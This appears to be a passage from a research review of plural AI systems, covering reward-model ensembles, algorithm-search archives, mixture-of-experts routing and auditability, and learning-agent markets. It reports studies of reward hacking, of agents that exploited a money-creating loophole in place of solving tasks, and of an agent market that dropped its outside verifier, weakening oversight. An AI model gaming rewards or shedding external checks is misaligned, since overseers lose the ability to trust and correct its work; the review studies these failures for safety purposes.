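These results probably overstate the ensemble's benefit. The large model both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment could not reveal errors that the large model passed on to all five smaller models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Members that diverge earlier in training therefore give more protection, but pretraining several models costs much more.

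Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are versions of one formula. It imagines an adversary who can shift weight towards the lowest scores, but pays a price for doing so. The resulting reward is

−β ln[(1/K) Σ e^(−rᵢ/β)]

where K is the number of reward models, rᵢ is the score from model i and β sets the adversary's price. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

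With β = 1, the exact formula scores the sound answer 5.8 and the answer that fools one model 4.2. The variance rule scores the second answer −5.1, lower than any member's score. Hahami and colleagues consider such a result too cautious. They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, although with five members its variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that disagreement among judges gives information only about errors specific to particular judges, not about errors they all share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when AI judges provide the reward in training, a doubt they share can become a consistent refusal in the trained model, even with a jury of judges.

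*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward when the ensemble's members disagree with each other or when the human annotators do. *UMM-RM* (2025) reduces computation by merging experts into one reward model, which leaves no separate scores to compare.

### Searches that keep an archive

Some systems keep many solutions while they search, even if the user wants only one at the end. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, maintains a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better programs, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

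Many such systems use MAP-Elites to prevent early leaders from filling the population. This method sorts solutions into a grid by their features and keeps only the highest scorer in each cell. In *RankEvolve* (2026), the features are a program's length and how much its text differs from that of other programs. A short program that scores 60 can survive alongside a long one that scores 90 because they occupy different cells. *RankEvolve* also divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. The populations can be small. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 algorithms on five islands.

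Ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, give mixed results on how much this variety contributes. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the system needed MAP-Elites to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and a simple list of the best programs did worse. *AdaEvolve* (2026) reports that creating islands as needed worked better than keeping a fixed number, but removing the written advice that the system gives the language model when progress stalls hurt performance most.

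The largest comparison gives less support to elaborate archives. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search designs on 12 combinations of models and mathematical problems, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline always modified the best program found so far. The full design of OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, beat this baseline on most of the 12 combinations in only 3% of resampled comparisons. A design that picked a random earlier program 20% of the time beat it on most combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons, but this result was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of designs tested.

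These searches were limited to 1,600 outputs or fewer and covered only three problems, so archives could still help in longer searches. Gupta and colleagues give good reason to distrust small ablations, because chance makes results vary widely between runs.

Keeping several search designs at first and then selecting among them worked better. One schedule started 12 searches and cut them to five after a quarter of a full run, two after half and one after three quarters. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five complete runs of the baseline and 84.54% for five different designs without pruning, all using the same amount of computation. Early scores predicted final scores well enough to make the pruning useful.

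### What a single solution makes easier

Variety is valuable mainly when something can pick out the good alternatives. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if the other 255 attempts are wrong, so a person who cannot check the answers may be better off with the narrower model's higher pass@1. Making 256 attempts also takes about 256 times as much computation as making one, and having five models of equal size judge every loan takes about five times as much as using one. Archives also require a lot of computation when each solution is hard to test. According to *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026), the amount is prohibitive for large programs that run on graphics processors.

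With a single model, an overseer also has only one thing to test. Suppose the bank can pay people to examine 3,000 decisions. If a model makes a particular serious mistake once in 1,000 decisions, examining 3,000 of its decisions would have about a 5% chance of missing it. If the bank divided the work equally between five models, it would examine only 600 decisions from each, and would have about a 55% chance of missing a mistake that only one of them makes at that rate. Testing the models' combined decisions would avoid dividing the work, but would reveal less about each model and might have to be repeated whenever their weights changed.

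D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for each required behaviour, because ordinary test scores do not guarantee it. Their results also imply that the bank needs to repeat these tests whenever it retrains its model with a new seed, even on the same data, because retraining produces a different model.

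## Experiments on the experts inside one network

A mixture of experts is an unusually easy plural system to study, because anyone who can run one can see which components its router selects for each token of text. In a language model of this kind, many layers each have their own router and experts. The other parts of a layer, such as the attention mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens, process every token.

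### From scores to an output

Suppose one layer has four experts, and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The results are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the layer uses only its top two experts, it rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, so its output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's.

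Li points out that an expert gets no training signal from a token if the router doesn't select it for that token. An expert can therefore improve only on the tokens that the router sends it.

### How a few experts take over

Early in training, all the experts perform poorly and the router's scores are largely accidental. An expert that scores slightly higher receives more tokens, so training improves it more, and the router learns to score it higher still. This can end in routing collapse, which *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) describes as a state in which a few experts receive most of the tokens while many others stay almost idle.

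*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) shows that two experts, a softmax router and positive feedback are enough to make the load switch abruptly from an even split to a lopsided one. Reversing the conditions that caused the switch does not immediately undo it.

The compounding resembles the multiplicative update rule, but a neglected expert recovers more slowly. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, trace this to how training changes the router. An expert with a low probability contributes little to the output, so training barely adjusts its score. Each adjustment also has little effect, because changing a score moves a low probability less than a moderate one. With two experts and a steady advantage for the neglected one, the recovery time is roughly inversely proportional to its starting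 probability. An expert that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, compared with about 1.5 times as long under the multiplicative rule.

That calculation assumes that every expert still contributes something. When a layer uses only its top few experts, an expert that is never selected gets no signal.

### Penalising uneven use

Developers usually prevent collapse by adding a balancing loss to the main training loss:

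N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. The next table shows the result for four experts when each token goes to one expert and fᵢ equals Pᵢ.

| Pattern of use | Share of each expert | Balancing loss | Effective number by influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collapse | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 1 |
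| One dominant expert | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.08 | 1.92 |
| Two experts in use | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Even use | 0.25 each | 1 | 4 |

Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) note in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* that in this simple case the loss equals N divided by the effective number by influence, so reducing the loss raises the effective number towards N. The loss acts as a soft floor on influence, but only on average over a batch. If four kinds of text each go to a different expert, the loss reaches its minimum of 1 even though every token depends on a single expert.

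The reasons for balancing are mostly practical. Idle experts waste parameters, and an overloaded expert can delay the others when they run on different chips. According to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), this loss is still the dominant method for large models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The main alternative, described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), adds no extra loss. It gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score before choosing the top few. During training, the system lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones in small steps. In the earlier example, if the third expert's bias reached 1.5, its score for selection would rise from 0 to 1.5, and it would replace the second expert, whose score is 1. The method avoids a conflict between the balancing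 loss and the main task, but it does not always balance well. In tests reported in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), the busiest expert's load, relative to the average, rose sharply as the number of experts grew.

Both methods respond only to how much work each expert gets. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out that balancing losses give the router no information about which other experts would have predicted a particular token better. An underused expert may therefore receive tokens that do not suit it.

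### When balance works against specialisation

If a batch consists entirely of legal documents, a balancing loss computed on it pushes the router to spread the legal text over every expert, so none can specialize in it. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that early systems had this problem because they computed the loss on small batches, whose tokens often came from one subject. Alibaba's Qwen3 models compute it over a much larger and more varied batch, which lets some experts process most of the legal text while others process most of the code.

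Candocia and colleagues used data with a known structure to test the effect of balancing. Each data point came from one of six clusters, and each cluster had its own linear rule for turning inputs into outputs. The researchers trained models with 16 experts, with and without a penalty for using the experts unevenly. They counted a run as a success if the trained model closely matched the true rules and clusters.

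| Strength of penalty | Effective number, equal clusters | Effective number, unequal clusters | Success, equal clusters | Success, unequal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.82 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.4 or more | higher | higher | 25–45% | 25–45% |

Without a penalty, the models used almost exactly the right effective number of experts, which was 6 for equal clusters and 3.79 for unequal ones. A mild penalty spread the work more widely and did no harm. A strong penalty made most runs fail, even when the clusters were the same size. The researchers could reduce an unpenalised model to about six experts without losing accuracy, while one with a strong penalty needed nearly all 16.

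Spare experts were still useful at the start. Models with only as many experts as clusters often failed, especially when there were many clusters. Success rose sharply at about m ln m experts for m clusters, which is roughly 11 experts for six clusters and 60 for twenty. Spare experts help because experts start in random places and every cluster needs at least one nearby. As with Gupta and colleagues' search schedule, starting with many candidates and letting selection reduce them worked best.

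Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that real text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts. Experts in a language model are therefore less likely than those in this test to have nothing useful to do, and balancing may harm the model less. The experiment still shows that a high effective number can come from the penalty alone, so a high number is weak evidence that a network needs all its components.

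Balance and specialisation can also coexist. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that tokens can be divided among experts so that the experts learn very different things while each handles the same number of tokens. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a division. Molodtsov and colleagues balance the load between groups of experts and encourage specialisation within each group. Their 7-billion-parameter model had 40% better balance than OLMoE, an open model of similar size, and 5.6% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

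### One objective for every expert

A balanced mixture of experts is plural in computation, because many components contribute to its output, but not in aims. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give the usual training objective as

L = L(prediction) + αL(balance) + βL(router)

The first term measures errors in predicting the next token, the second is the balancing loss, and the third regulates the router's scores. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. Training adjusts the router and all the experts to reduce this single total.

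Training therefore does not reward the experts for exposing each other's mistakes. If the training data reward flattery, for example, training pushes every expert that handles the relevant tokens toward flattery. Drexler proposes giving proposers and critics opposing objectives, which these experts do not have.

Each expert contributes to a list of numbers that the next layer processes, so the experts do not produce competing answers either. A bank that relied on one mixture of experts would therefore have no disagreement between estimates to act on, however many experts contributed. Removing an expert leaves the same network with a part missing, and may not show what an independent model would have estimated.

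A mixture of experts could still help with oversight if its parts were easier to understand, test and remove than those of an ordinary network.

### Are experts readable parts?

Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features have to overlap, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Experts might reduce this problem, since each has to represent only the features in its own share of the inputs.

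Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this idea with small artificial networks. Each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. One network kept its 20 dimensions together, and the others divided them among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Superposition fell as the number of experts rose. However, the undivided network always reconstructed the features more accurately, because superposition let it store more of them. This gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

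Dividing a network into experts did not guarantee readable parts. In another test, the researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts, from ordinary random starting points. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly. The experiments used artificial data and left out most of what a language model contains.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with ordinary dense layers, which use all their neurons for every token, in 12 real language models. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech, programming code and the typesetting language LaTeX, from between 1 and 64 neurons. One neuron in an expert was often almost enough to detect a concept, whereas dense layers usually needed several. The advantage was greater in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

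Size alone does not explain the difference, because OLMoE did better than a dense model from the same family that used seven times as many parameters per token. The method may have favored the experts, though. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting, and they reported the best expert for each concept.

Herbst and colleagues then tried to label whole experts. A language model read the 20 passages on which an expert had the largest effect and wrote a one-sentence description of what it did. A second model used the description to judge whether the expert was active on each of 20 other passages, ten on which it was and ten on which other experts were. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, another continued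 patents and legal documents, and a third dealt with the provinces and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues concluded that most experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects.

They also wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left a given expert out 80% of the time. An expert chosen at random would be left out more often, 87.5% of the time, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token.

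Lasy and colleagues give reasons to distrust short labels for experts. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many simpler features, to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They then grouped the features by meaning. If an expert had one subject, all 20 should fall into one group, while random features would fall into about 17. The features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts are somewhat more coherent than random collections of features, but most cover many unrelated things.

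The two findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Herbst and colleagues built their labels from the passages on which each expert had its strongest effect. A label could describe those passages well but miss most of the expert's other uses, which may be the ones that matter to an auditor.

Lasy and colleagues instead built descriptions from several features at once. On gpt-oss-20b, these scored 0.49 for predicting when an expert would be active, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on the words the expert usually processed. Even the better descriptions are still too unreliable for an auditor to depend on.

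Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, argue that whole experts are the wrong unit to study. They gave six models text from five areas (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code), ranked neurons by how much they contributed to each layer's output, and compared the top 6.25% across samples. Samples from the same area shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different areas shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

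The specialised neurons were spread unevenly over several experts. On average across kinds of text, 66% to 83% of the neurons important only for one kind were in the 13% to 23% of experts that held more than their share of them. The router also tended to select these experts more often for that kind of text. An expert can therefore partly specialise in medicine while also doing substantial work on code and chat.

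This makes auditing harder, because turning off the experts that lean towards medicine would damage other abilities and leave some medical neurons running. Watching experts during training can also mislead auditors. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of individual neurons kept shifting during pretraining, even while the ranking of whole experts looked stable. Studies disagree on how far safety behaviour is concentrated in a few experts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* found it mostly distributed.

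### Keeping only the useful experts

Wang and colleagues designed EMO so that small groups of experts could work without the others. During training, EMO's router first chooses a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document must use experts from the pool. The documents have no subject labels, but tokens in a document usually share a subject, so experts that often work together come to specialise in related material. The pool's size varies at random, so the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. The researchers also had to balance the load across many documents at once, because balancing over only a few would have spread each document across all the experts and worked against the pools.

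EMO has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 for each token. Wang and colleagues trained it and a standard model of the same design on a trillion tokens. The complete EMO model scored within two points of the standard one on all five groups of tests, though slightly lower on four. The researchers then deleted all but the experts most relevant to each subject.

| Share of experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
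|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

One worked example was enough to find a suitable group of experts. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the standard model's groups included prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included health, film reviews and US politics. This suggests that the experts' muddled roles in ordinary models come partly from how developers train those models, and that a different training rule can make the roles easier to interpret with few drawbacks.

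These groups of experts could help with oversight. Wang and colleagues suggest investigating cases where a mathematics question strongly activates experts associated with creative writing, or turning off groups linked to gambling in an app for children. But their experiments measured how well the network performs on a subject after the other experts are removed. They did not test whether removing a subject's own experts eliminates the network's ability in that subject. Some of that ability could remain in other experts or in the parts of the network that every token uses.

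They also tried repairing one part of the model by training a group of 32 experts further and putting it back into the full model. The full model then performed better than the original, but not as well as the 32 experts on their own, so a change to one group may have weaker effects once the other experts are back.

### Training experts separately

FlexOlmo makes removal more reliable by training the experts apart. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed it for organisations that want to improve a shared model without handing over their data. It works as follows:

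1. Every data owner receives the same public model and makes a copy of its expert layers.
2. The owner trains only this copy and its row in the router, the numbers that determine when the router selects it. The public expert runs alongside it but does not change.
3. The developers combine the owners' experts and stack their rows to form one router. To remove an owner's contribution, they delete its expert and its row.

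In the main test, the researchers combined the public model with seven experts trained on data such as news, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles but had little effect on other tasks. The owner's data had changed nothing else in the model, so deleting the expert removed everything the model had learned from that data. The only possible exception is an optional last step that adjusts all the router's rows together on public data, which could leave a trace of the deleted expert in the remaining rows.

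The combined model can still leak data while an expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether they could reproduce what followed. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents, the combined model reproduced 0.7%, and the public model, which had never trained on these data, reproduced 0.1%.

Separate training can also perform worse than joint training. In a smaller test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data with twice as much computation. With the same computation, and therefore half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3.

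The experts have to learn to work together, which limits their independence. A version that skipped training alongside the fixed public expert averaged only 38.8. This training makes the experts compatible, but it also ties them all to one public model, so they may share faults.

FlexOlmo's experts still learn to predict the next token, but each owner chooses the data its own expert trains on. An owner could train its expert on slanted news. The other owners could remove that expert without retraining the rest if they noticed the slant and controlled the router.

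## Experiments with markets of learning agents

In a market of learning agents, each agent has its own account. An agent, which may be a few lines of code or a language model with a particular prompt, pays for the chance to act, earns money if its work proves useful, and is removed if its money runs out. In a mixture of experts, by contrast, one training signal adjusts every part, so no expert gains or loses based on its own record. Researchers have built markets of this kind since the 1980s, originally to work out which steps deserve credit when a reward arrives only after a long series of them.

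### The bucket brigade and its loophole

John Holland's bucket brigade was a method for sharing reward among rules that act in sequence, described by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Each rule had a condition, an action and a "strength" that served as its money. Rules whose conditions matched the situation made bids based on their strength. The highest bidders acted and paid their bids to the rules that had acted just before them. Only the last rules in a series received the outside reward, but over many attempts these payments passed part of it back to the earlier rules.

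Suppose a bank handles each loan application in three steps, with one agent acting at each step, and the system earns 10 for a correct decision.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, which extracts the applicant's figures | 4 to the system | 6 from the checker | 2 |
| Checker, which compares them with tax records | 6 to the reader | 9 from the decider | 3 |
| Decider, which approves or refuses the loan | 9 to the checker | 10 as the reward | 1 |

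The payments between agents cancel, so the profits add up to 6, the reward minus the reader's opening payment. If the checker does visibly poor work and the decider bids only 5 for it, the checker loses 1 while the reader still earns 2. But if nobody notices the fault until the decision turns out wrong, the decider loses 9 and the checker keeps its profit. The checker bears the loss only later, once deciders that overpay for its work have gone bankrupt and the remaining ones bid less.

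Holland's system allowed several rules to be active at once, and they usually shared the reward, so an agent could profit while lowering the total reward. Suppose a fourth agent joins at the last step and its interference lowers the reward from 10 to 8. If it pays 1 to take part and receives half the reward, it gains 3 while the system loses 2. The decider, which paid 9 and received 4, soon goes bankrupt. Kwee and colleagues add that Holland's system did not conserve money, so it could create money from nothing.

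### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum's 1996 Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, closed the loophole by making everything the property of some agent. At any moment, one agent owns the right to act on the whole task. The highest bidder buys this right from it, acts, and collects any reward plus the next buyer's payment. To interfere with the loan decision, the fourth agent would have to outbid the decider's 9 and would then receive at most 8. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes the resulting price as an estimate of the future reward from using an agent.

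Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, explain the principle behind the design. If everything has an owner, all trade is voluntary and every payment by one agent goes to another, then a newcomer can profit only by increasing what the system earns from outside. This assumes that the other agents make only profitable trades, but agents that make unprofitable ones tend to go broke.

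The agents began as random computer code. Agents that became rich created mutated copies of themselves, gave them starting capital and usually took a tenth of the copies' profits. In Blocks World, a puzzle in which the player copies a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time, the system learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved problems with stacks of at most eight blocks.

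Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happened when they changed the market's rules. When the system did not conserve money, the agents learned to exploit whatever created money and left the puzzles unsolved. When money leaked out too fast, the economy collapsed to essentially random agents. In another version, the auction chose its winner at random, with higher bids more likely to win, and the system never got past six blocks. These tests support the claim that success depended on the market's rules and not just on having many agents.

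The system was hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues' version of a later Hayek machine typically reached stacks of five blocks and then stopped improving. They also installed five agents that could together solve stacks of any height. This worked until they let the agents create children, after which progress slowed greatly. They suspected that the children disrupted a working team, because the bidding rule let every newcomer win its auctions.

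### An auction with an optimal equilibrium

Baum had noticed that the system would act optimally if every agent bid the true long-term value of its action, but this did not explain why self-interested agents would do so. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding the true value is then the safest policy in any single auction, because a higher bid adds only wins that cost more than they are worth and a lower bid gives up profitable ones.

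The value of winning depends on the next auction:

v = r + γb

where r is the immediate reward, b is the highest bid for the situation that the agent leaves behind, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If the bids at the last step are correct, this formula gives correct values for the step before it, and so on back to the start. The highest bidder at each step is then the agent whose action leads to the largest total reward.

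The seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so the system has to supply the difference. An agent can then bid far too much at no cost to itself and inflate the prices of earlier steps. A less useful agent can also win every time. Suppose one agent values a step at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. Neither gains by changing its bid, so the first agent keeps winning.

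Chang and colleagues solved both problems by giving every agent a copy with the same ability. The two value each step equally, so the top two bids match and the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. They proved that bidding true long-term values is then a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its bid alone, and that these bids produce an optimal policy. The proof does not guarantee that learning agents will reach this equilibrium, although in small simulations the versions with copies did better than those without. The copies encourage truthful bids, but they share every fault, so they do not provide a check on the work.

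Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, point out that competition between exact copies of an agent leaves them no profit. In the loan example, with no costs and no discounting, all three agents would bid 10 and earn nothing, so their owners would have no reason to take part. Having no competition is worse, because a checker without rivals can buy the reader's work for almost nothing, leaving the reader unable to cover its costs. In a simulated network of translators, the market failed when each step had a single agent and recovered when each had several with slightly different costs. Only two of the four bidding methods kept the market stable with two agents per step, but all four succeeded with four agents per step.

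This gives a designer a practical reason to keep several similar agents at every step, apart from any safety argument. Gemp and colleagues then tried the idea with language models. On a test of gathering information from different publishers, their market succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a single agent using the same model. A single agent using a larger model reached 79% but cost about ten times as much as the market. On a test of questions that need several facts, the market only matched the single agent, at 85%. A central model scored the situation for all the bidders, so an error in its scores could have misled all of them. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

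### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent has one prompt for deciding whether to act, another for acting, a fixed bid and some money. All of them use the same frozen model, meaning that training never changes its parameters, so the agents differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth. The market follows these rules:

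1. At each step, every agent looks at the current state of the task and decides whether to bid. The highest bidder wins and acts alone.
2. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the system if it is the first to act, and keeps any reward.
3. Agents pay rent at regular intervals, which gradually drains the money of those that do nothing useful.
4. The system removes bankrupt agents. To replace them, the model writes variations on the richest agents' prompts and corrected versions of failed agents' prompts.
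5. A new agent's bid is slightly above the highest rival bid at the first step for which it is eligible. This guarantees it at least one trial, and its bid never changes afterwards.

Even when each agent's bid is fixed, the winning bid can come to reflect value. If a step is worth 9 and the usual winner bids 6, that winner accumulates money and produces children, which bid slightly more and take over its work. Their children bid higher still, until a newcomer bids more than 9 and goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the value of the best available agent, provided the same situation keeps recurring and good newcomers keep appearing.

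The experiments covered five tasks, with agents that could each do only part of the work. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the agents were planners, executors and verifiers that wrote only short passages. In the finance task, each agent could use only one of four tools. The comparisons included "complete" agents, which had access to everything, and GEA, a method in which complete agents improve by sharing experience.

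| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best | 51.9% for one complete agent |
| Questions about company filings | 52.5% mean, 65.0% best | 45% for one complete agent, 50% for debate, 50% for GEA |
| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | 1.8% mean and 5.0% best for GEA |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one complete agent, 80.2 for a specialised method |
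| Moving data between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 mean, 657 best | 930 for OpenEvolve |

The market's headline result on MATH was a rise in accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the complete agent's 51.9%, but the ablation results show that this was the best run. The mean was 43.9%, 8 points below the complete agent. The 51.9% is an officially reported score that Qi and colleagues did not measure themselves. Training greatly improved a group of weak agents, but a typical run did not beat one complete agent. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, repeats the 57% without saying that it came from the best run.

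Small tests make some of the other results uncertain. The finance test had only 20 questions, so the market's main score of 60% put it just two questions ahead of debate. In chip design, a complete agent with the same language model had reached 43.1, so most of the improvement over the specialised method came from using a language model at all. The cloud task gives the strongest evidence, because even the average of three attempts cost 28% less than OpenEvolve's result. John reports that the team still plans to compare such groups with single models on equal computing budgets.

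The finance ablations suggest that replacing agents matters more than the auction. Mean accuracy fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, a difference of about one question. Accuracy fell to 33.5% when the system stopped copying successful agents and to 26.0% when it stopped creating new ones from failures. On MATH, changing the rent or the size of the reward lowered the mean by 2 to 5 points, much less than the 13-point gap between the original system's mean and its best run.

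### Where influence ends up

The system has a single winner at each step, so its effective number by influence is 1. No other agent can outvote a bad action, and later winners can at most repair it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, propose dividing the task into many goods, so that several agents could act at once on the parts they own. They leave open how to compute the prices and how to divide a task that the agents can only partly observe.

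Over a whole task, influence can still be spread among several agents. Qi and colleagues added an agent with all four tools to the finance market to see whether a single agent would take over. The new agent briefly multiplied, then shrank back to one copy while the specialists grew more numerous. They attribute this to its prompt having filled with general cautions, while the specialists' prompts had become more exact about their own tools. This was one test on one task, and all the agents used the same model.

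The science task shows more concentration. Descendants of a single executor agent carried nine of the eleven successful attempts in one training run. Verifiers took three of the ten steps in one early success, but none in a later one with a perfect score, which involved only a planner, an executor and an agent that wrote the answer. Verifiers were still in the population but judged that they were not needed, apparently because the executor's prompt now told it to check its own work. Qi and colleagues present this as an efficient adaptation, and verifiers did return for a later, harder question. For an overseer, though, the market had dropped an outside check and left the executor to check itself.

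A verifier that uses the same model might have missed the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues measured how often this happens in their prediction-market experiments.

### Ten traders with the same model

In the main experiments, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. The traders bought shares from an automatic market maker, which set prices with a cost function:

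C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of shares sold for each answer and b, set at 100, controls how far a bet moves the price. A trader pays the increase in C. For example, a trader with $100 that is certain of an answer priced at 50 cents spends $50 under the study's betting rule, and this raises the price to about 70 cents.

When the errors of honest traders had a correlation of 0.70, ten such traders were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more did not help. The traders were all correct or all wrong on far more questions than independent traders would have been.

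| Number of traders | Accuracy | Effective number by independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

The markets scored slightly below the single agent, but the margins of error overlap, so the results show no benefit rather than definite harm.

### The effect of preference training

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred in comparisons. They measured the correlation between copies of a model before and after DPO.

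| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tulu results are more reliable because the Princeton model performed close to chance before DPO. A further stage of reinforcement learning on the smaller Tulu model added only 0.03, which is within the margin of error.

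The formula for the correlation between copies' errors helps explain the rise. Let s be a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and let m be the average of s over all questions. If copies answer independently, the correlation is Var(s)/(m(1 − m)). Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. If it has a 70% chance on every question, the correlation is 0, and a majority vote of nine copies would be right about 90% of the time. If it is always right on the same 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, the correlation is 1, and voting does not improve accuracy. Training that makes a model's answers more consistent therefore tends to raise the correlation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, from 1.0 to 0.3 also raised the correlation, from 0.54 to 0.85.

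These ablations compare copies of one model, so they don't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike. The training made the larger Tulu model 10 points more accurate, so a higher correlation doesn't mean that the training was a mistake. Someone using a single copy would be better off with the trained version, but extra copies of it add less than extra copies of the untrained one.

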